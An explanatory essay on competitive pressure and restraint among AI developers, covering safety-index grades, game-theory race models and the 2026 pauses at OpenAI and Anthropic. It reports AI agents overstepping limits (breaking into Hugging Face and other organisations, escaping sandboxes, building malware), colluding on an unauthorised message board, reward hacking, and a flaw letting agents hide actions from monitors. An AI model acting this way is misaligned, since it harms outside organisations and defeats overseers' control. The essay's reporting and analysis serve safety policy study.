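|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
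| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes in scores between years mean little, because the institute has added indicators and the panel has changed slightly. The drop in xAI's score is harder to dismiss, although this was also the first time xAI failed to return the survey.

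Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return it either, and these four companies have the four lowest scores. Their practices may be worse, or they may just disclose less. The institute admits that it often can't tell which, and that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It's also debatable whether one of the indicators measures safety practice, since it records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

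The index is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose more safety work than the other six. It doesn't estimate how likely any company is to build something dangerous. The best overall grade was a C+, so even the top-ranked developer fell well short of the experts' standards.

Two newer sets of ratings test models instead of companies' practices. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes tests of whether users can get round the refusals with common tricks. But a company could train a model to refuse perfectly and still be unwilling to postpone a training run.

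iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the testing company Gray Swan, which cover more kinds of behaviour. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing. Because results can be this uneven across one company's models, no single score is a good measure of how cautious the company is.

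### A careless developer far behind the frontier

A careless developer can decide for everyone only if it can build a dangerous system, so the n in the formula counts only the developers able to take the step. In April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable on the leaderboard the institute consulted. The companies with the worst safety grades were not leading in capability that year.

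Developers that are far behind could still matter later. Better methods and more chips put a given level of capability within reach of more developers. If a harmful step is open to one developer this year and to five in a few years, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that somebody takes it rises from 10% to 41%. Holding back a developer that is far behind achieves little immediately, but a rule in place before it catches up could matter a great deal. The time available to introduce that rule depends on how far ahead the leaders are.

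### A developer that releases its model openly

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, modify it or try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. One company's decision to publish therefore leaves many later decisions to strangers. If each of 1,000 users had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of using a model dangerously, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

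Gray Swan's results suggest that many open models also start with weaker protection. iAfrica reported that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Within 15 attempts, hidden instructions succeeded against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Openly releasing a model that couldn't do serious harm even in careless hands carries little of this risk and lets outside researchers study it. For a model that could do serious harm, restraint has to come before publication. A developer that discovers a problem in a closed model can switch it off, but once the weights are published, neither the developer nor anyone else can do so.

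### A careful developer that misjudges its own safety range

OpenAI did best on risk assessment in the July 2026 index because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. Between 11 and 13 July, about five weeks after the experts' evidence ended, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

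Anthropic, which ranked first overall, had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Agents from Meta and Google also reached outside systems during tests or training in 2026. In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after such incidents.

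These incidents best fit the problem of poor measurement. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for dangerous abilities and wrongly believed that the tests couldn't affect anyone outside. In Carlsmith's terms, they had overestimated their safety range. Because the failures occurred during testing and training, limits on public release would not have prevented them.

These failures aren't a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, because they didn't come from a single step that several developers had considered and only the most optimistic one took. But four leading developers had similar failures in one year, so they seem to share some mistaken assumptions about how well they can contain their agents. That resembles the bottom row of the table on shared judgements, where a majority vote offers no protection. A check by someone who doesn't share those assumptions would be more useful.

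The damage was limited and the developers could correct their mistakes, so the incidents were not a loss of control in Carlsmith's sense. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests went well, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the incidents. A developer with no reported incidents isn't necessarily safer, because it may have looked less carefully or kept quiet about what it found.

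### Whose safety range?

A reader of Carlsmith's essays objected that his model seems to assume a single frontier and a single safety range, when every developer has its own and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The reader also found "safety range" ambiguous, since it could mean what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or what it could deploy safely given the mistakes that real organisations make. The incidents of 2026 show how much the two can differ.

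Carlsmith replied that he had already allowed for differences between developers and had left out the other complications to keep the model simple. He accepted that the frontier and the range aren't independent, but still found it natural to think of risk as growing with capability and safety work as having to keep up.

The reply is enough to defend a toy model, but the objection shows a limit of the unilateralist's curse, which assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Suppose one developer's safety range ends at 85 and another's at 70, and both could build a system at 80. The first developer would be right to judge the step safe for itself, even if most developers voted against it. If it then built the system without trouble, the second developer would still be wrong to follow.

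An approval gate could deal with this by having each developer submit evidence about its own safeguards. A single limit for everyone would be simpler to check, but it would have to be set at 70 to cover the weaker developer, and the stronger one would have to give up a system it could have built safely. The stronger developer would then have a reason to share its safety techniques, because raising the weaker developer's range would allow the common limit to rise.

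## How competition makes cautious developers hurry

A developer can judge the danger of its next system correctly, care about that danger, and still go ahead too soon because a rival might finish first. Rivalry raises the risk a cautious developer will accept, because waiting may mean losing the race. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor goes ahead because it overrates the system.

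There is little direct evidence from inside AI companies that competition makes cautious developers hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions safety researchers who left leading labs in 2024, some of them from OpenAI's superalignment team, because they worried that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. But they were one side in a dispute, and a company may set tight deadlines because it wants revenue, not because it fears a rival. Most of the argument comes from game theory, in which researchers work out what each player would do given what it expects from the others. These models can't predict what real companies will do, but they help researchers identify what makes a race more or less dangerous.

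### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum called µ. Every value is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions hold a team back.
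4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. If µ is large, teams differ widely in capability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

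If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams have no reason to change course when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

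s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). This holds if µ is smaller than en, and otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off with complete safety, since each would still win half the time, with no risk of disaster. But if both promised this, either could improve its chances of winning by cutting safety a little, which would give the other a reason to do the same.

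### More teams, more enmity and more information

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases. It gives the chance of disaster for three levels of knowledge.

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
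| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own AI riskier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms means a larger share goes to speed. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

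Less enmity always helps in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce it by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because if it were more careful, the second team would be tempted to overtake it. Teams that know nothing about capability can't tell when the race is close, so they can't cut safety in response.

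*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that secrecy can also reduce safety, because hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. Firms in this model choose their speed over time, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to one another. Knowing that a rival is close behind may make a developer hurry, but it also needs to know whether the rival is holding back before it can safely do the same.

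How much a shortcut helps also depends on how predictable technological progress is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 to gain speed over a rival that pauses. If the two start level, racing raises the country's chance of winning from 50% to 54% when luck plays a large part (an uncertainty of 1 in the model), and to 82% when progress is much more predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1).

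Faster safety research would help, but it may not end the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause, race or choose any speed in between, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all make a safe pace easier to sustain. But when the hazard grows in proportion to how far the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Firms might therefore still have a reason to race even if automated alignment research nearly kept up with capabilities.

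### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will and a hare otherwise.

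In his example, a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligent AI first, and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%. We can work out which game this produces by valuing the country's own victory at 1, a shared outcome at m and extinction at 0.

If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 0.9m to the country and rushing is worth 0.5. Restraint is therefore better when m is above about 0.56, even if there is no treaty and the country doesn't care about the rival.

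If the rival rushes, the country's payoffs depend on v, the value it places on the rival's victory. Holding back is worth 0.4v. If both rush and each is equally likely to come first, rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2v, which is more than 0.4v for any v up to 1. The next table uses a v of 0.5 and an m of 0.75, halfway between the values of the two victories.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
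| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival sees its own position in the same way, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both rush. In either case, neither side wants to change course alone. Mutual restraint is worth nearly twice as much to each of them as mutual rushing.

The game changes if the country considers its rival's victory as bad as extinction. Then v is 0, a shared outcome halfway between the two victories is worth only 0.5, and restraint is worth 0.45 even if the rival holds back. Rushing is now better whatever the rival does, though both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual rushing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, the game is a stag hunt again only if v is above about 0.11. How bad it would be to lose to an authoritarian state therefore affects which game the two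 sides are playing, as well as the stakes.

Carlsmith points out that if both sides rush, the second project may add its own risk. If humanity had to survive both projects and their failures were independent, its chance of survival would be only 20%. With the values in the table, mutual rushing would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back alone, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

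In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if AI could provide a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then a race would also be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

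*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, much more bleakly, that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe gives nobody a reason to wait. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. That conclusion is right if a player's choice doesn't affect the risk it faces. But in Carlsmith's example, rushing against a rival that holds back raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and that difference does not cancel. The disagreement is therefore about whether one side's restraint would make the world noticeably safer.

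### What each side expects of the other

In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what the players expect. Let q be the country's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. With the values in the table, restraint is better when:

0.675q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.50q + 0.35(1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 46%. A country that is 60% confident in its rival should hold back, and one that is 40% confident should rush, even if they agree about every danger. If the country minded its rival's victory less, with v at 0.8 and m at 0.9, it would need only about 23% confidence to hold back.

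Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If a government declares that its rival is certain to race, the rival has reason to expect a race, and its response then seems to prove the government right. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A country therefore has a reason to show that it is willing to hold back, provided its rival can believe it.

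Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If a developer is 90% sure that each of its five rivals will hold back, and treats their decisions as independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five will. With ten rivals, it can be only 35% sure that all of them will.

A developer that thinks the risk isn't real fits neither game. It would rush whether or not its rivals did, so reassurance from them gives it no reason to stop. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, it wouldn't even want an agreement for everyone to slow down, because it sees no danger for the agreement to remove.

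A developer like this can also make the others less careful. Once they know it will rush, q is zero for all of them and promising to wait for one another becomes pointless. But if it is too far behind to win, they can ignore it for now.

### The dangerous valley

Even without competition, a developer's choice can differ from what is best for everyone. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but still too dangerous for society. The cause is an externality, meaning harm that falls on people who didn't make the decision.

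The company in the earlier invented example stood to earn $10 billion from deploying a system and to bear $100 billion of a $2 trillion catastrophe. On average, it gains from deployment if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If its earnings are the only benefit, society gains only if the chance is below 0.5%. In the valley between those two figures, the company gains from a deployment that leaves society worse off on average.

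At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the company chooses not to deploy the system out of self-interest. Safety work that lowers the chance to 5% makes deployment profitable, and society then faces $100 billion of expected damage from a system that would otherwise have stayed unused. Further safety work that brought the chance below 0.5% would make deployment worthwhile for everyone.

Competition widens the gap between the risk a company would accept and the risk society should accept. If holding back would also lose the company $5 billion of existing business to a competitor, it would deploy at any risk below 15%. Society's limit stays at 0.5%, because customers moving from one company to another doesn't reduce the harm a catastrophe would do.

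Guest and colleagues consider alignment research extremely valuable, but they worry about research that stops halfway while the developer alone decides what to do with the result. They suggest that governments license risky systems and that developers protect model weights so that fewer people can make such a decision.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The usual defence of hurrying is that restraint would leave the future to someone less careful. Time describes the fear that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will decide what happens. AI Impacts reports a related objection, that criticism of AI companies mostly discourages the careful ones. The argument has four premises:

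- If we hold back, someone else will build the system anyway.
- Their system would be worse than ours, because they are less careful or would misuse its power.
- By building it first, we can prevent that harm.
- The harm we prevent is greater than the risk we add by hurrying.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the version that applies to states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every cognitive task. Supporters of racing assume that AGI will soon be feasible, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who gets it, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They can add that racing would bring AGI's benefits sooner, that alignment researchers need advanced systems, both to study and to help with their research, and that even a short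 lead may become decisive once AI speeds up its own development.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that a rival is bound to build AGI whatever others do. They argued in 2025 that states were not yet in a race, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and companies published many leading models. A state that began racing could therefore prompt another to race against it. This evidence applies better to states than to companies, which already compete directly for customers and staff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

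The claim that the other side is worse also needs evidence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that "they" can mean DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China, depending on who is speaking. Each company can use the argument against the others, but they can't all be the safest. In Carlsmith's example, a country that wrongly thinks it is the safer one may raise the risk from 50% to 60% by winning the race. No developer scored above a C+ in the 2026 safety index, so a company's confidence in its own caution is weak evidence that its rivals are worse.

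Coming first may not prevent the harm, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a developer might need a large lead to dominate, and that rivals could close the gap by stealing the model or sabotage the project before it was finished. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only level five would stop the most determined states. A careful company also has to know how to use its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts that companies that care about alignment should try to reach dangerous AI before those that don't, but says this makes no practical difference until someone knows how to align such systems.

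The final premise compares the harm prevented with the risk added. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and a preventive war, and argue that technical alignment would directly remove only the first. Laws and treaties take time, and a race shortens the time available. A race also hurts safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. Alignment researchers may well need stronger systems, which is a reason to build the next one eventually but not to rush past it.

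The paper's payoff tables are less convincing than these arguments. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because domination is uncertain. Racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but that order depends on cooperation being feasible and valuable, which supporters of racing deny.

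The argument for racing is strongest when a rival is certain to build the system, the rival is clearly more dangerous, and a lead would give the more careful side a real chance to prevent the harm. A poor safety record would establish only that the rival is more dangerous.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

If individual developers have reason to hurry even though all of them would be better off waiting, a rule could help them all. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when this would happen, using an evolutionary model in which developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. The developers compete in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast but have a probability p of losing everything.

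In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers split the prize just as two safe ones would, but they reach it s times sooner and each has a probability p of losing its share. They do better than two safe developers unless p exceeds 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer reaches the prize before a safe one and takes all of it, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

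| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Better for developers as a group | What most of them do | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Hurts |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

Regulation helps under a wider range of conditions when more than two developers compete in each race, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, most developers choose safety without a rule. They can even be more cautious than is good for them, and strict monitoring then lowers their average earnings.

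Han and colleagues make a good case for finding out how long a race is likely to last and how dangerous it is before regulating it. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, and in a disaster developers lose only what they could have won. With a speed advantage of 1.5, unsafe work therefore scores better in their model even at a 30% chance of disaster. That may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a failed product. If the disaster were a loss of control that harmed everyone, a safety rule would start to help at a risk far below the model's threshold of 33%.

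## What one developer can do alone

A developer can hold back without waiting for a law or a rival's promise. Carlsmith describes two ways to do this. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means slowing down to spend more time on safety work while staying ahead of its rivals. It can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though its rivals will then pass it.

Carlsmith writes that a developer might drop out of the race because it thinks the next step is too dangerous, or because it refuses to be the company that destroys humanity, even if it expects another company to do so. It may also hope to ease the pressure on the others a little, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. It would fall behind the frontier, but it could still publish safety research and would probably have more resources for it.

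A cautious company can slow down while it has a lead, or drop out, without anyone else's agreement. Neither requires an authority with power over every developer, and such an authority is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. But the company's choice doesn't bind other developers. Its lead lasts only until the next developer catches up, and dropping out removes only the danger it was adding itself.

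Even a long lead may not be enough against a careless rival. Suppose a developer delays its next system until it has done the work to make it safe. If the rival then builds an equally powerful system without doing that work, the world faces the same danger a few months later. The delay protects everyone else only if the rival adopts the safety techniques or the first developer uses its head start to strengthen defences against the rival's system.

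### How much safety work a lead buys

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November 2026 essay that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). These are one competitor's estimates, and developers can't easily see what their rivals are still training.

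In the earlier worked example, the next level was three months away and AI cut the safety work from 60 months to six, so the developer had to hold back for three months. A three-month lead is just enough, since it leaves time for the equivalent of 30 months of safety work at human speed. The table shows several versions of the example with a three-month lead over the next company and with a nine-month lead over China, the middle of Amodei's range.

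| Assumption | Restraint needed | With a three-month lead | With a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up all 60 months tenfold | 3 months | Just enough | 6 months to spare |
| Using AI adds 30 months of work | 6 months | 3 months short | 3 months to spare |
| AI cannot speed up 6 of the 60 months | 8.4 months | 5.4 months short | 0.6 months to spare |
| People do all the work | 57 months | 54 months short | 48 months short |

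No American company can use the full nine-month lead over China to slow down on its own, because another American company would pass it after three months. They could use the whole lead only by slowing down together.

Holding back can shorten the wait a little, because it frees chips and engineers for safety work. In the first row, the developer still has three months of safety work left when it stops. If the extra resources doubled the speed of that work, it would take six weeks.

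A lead is also hard to use twice. In the first row, the careful developer builds its system in month six, just as a rival that was three months behind becomes able to build one too. If the next level again takes three months to build and six to make safe, the rival gets there in month nine and the careful developer in month 12. By its second stop, the careful developer has no lead left to use and is dropping out of the race. Carlsmith adds that if everyone races to gain a lead to use later, nobody's lead may be very long.

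### When company policies call for restraint

Responsible scaling policies and similar documents are meant to set out in advance when a developer will hold back. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold for a dangerous ability, the developer has to wait until the required safeguards are in place.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

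On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might be this capable. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for all work on Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Many Astra projects had to stop until engineers moved them to more secure computing environments. So the policy did lead to restraint, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber concerns.

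The policy also had gaps. Astra played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run in which models used tools. The company concluded that it needed to go beyond the current framework and plans to revise it to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in 2026.

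### Exceptions for a less careful rival

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI left itself room to loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework objected to this exception.

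The exception makes some sense, because a second dangerous system may add little risk once the first is available to everyone. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. And if several developers had the same exception, each could justify lowering its standards by pointing to the last one that did. The least cautious developer would then influence the careful ones' standards, even if they always stayed somewhat safer.

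Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew Anthropic's ability to control them. Axios notes that the company rolled this commitment back in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic kept the option of burning a lead but stopped promising to drop out of the race. If leads last only a few months, the company may seldom have one it considers significant. The argument for the change is that a less careful developer would otherwise take over the frontier. That worry is reasonable, but the change makes Anthropic's restraint depend on how fast its rivals move as well as on how dangerous its own model is.

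Both companies still make broader promises. In his November essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI says it will respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. These promises don't mention a lead, but they depend on what the company's leaders believe, so an outsider would find it hard to use a test result to show that the company must stop.

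### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026. Two kinds of training were involved. Pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
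| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests using AI agents |
| OpenAI, autumn | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | Work on other versions |
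| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and prioritized safety and alignment research when moving projects to more secure environments. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". When it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experiments. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September.

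Some of the slowdown continued after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. On a fixed number of chips, monitored work that used to take ten weeks would take twelve. This slows development a little for as long as the monitoring continues, and a rival that skips the monitoring avoids the delay.

OpenAI paused training again after one of its agents reached the internet in September. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. The 11 days were enough for useful safety work, but the results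 also suggest that OpenAI had restarted training in August with serious weaknesses still in place.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while that pause was still in force. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, KTVU reported, and the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. OpenAI gave up a planned product but continued the series, and Gray Swan's comparison of models included a GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself prevent a company from using the model internally.

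### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had taken some steps before the summer that slowed its own work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February because the model was learning to exploit loopholes in its tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

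But Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and the incidents it reported in July happened during such evaluations. It then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges that Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning was probably smaller than OpenAI's. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review.

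Pausing tests is an unusual kind of restraint. It removes the danger that a model will attack someone during a test, but the developer also learns less about what the model can do. If it stopped testing but kept training, it could move beyond its safety range without noticing.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November came closer to what Carlsmith means by burning a lead. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

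A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. If AI made safety work ten times as fast, those six weeks would allow more than a year of work at human speed. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

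### Who could check the pauses

Most of what we know about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one partial exception. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and, on 22 October, reported several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. On 23 October, about three weeks after it restarted training, OpenAI gave its account of the restart.

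Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review, but it would cover the summer's incidents, not the November delay. Checking the delay would be harder, because someone would have to establish that the training run could otherwise have started on time. A company whose chips or data arrived late could describe the resulting delay as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but rivals deciding whether to slow down too would want more than its word.

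Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also complained that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. In her view, pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and doesn't require a delay of fixed length (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

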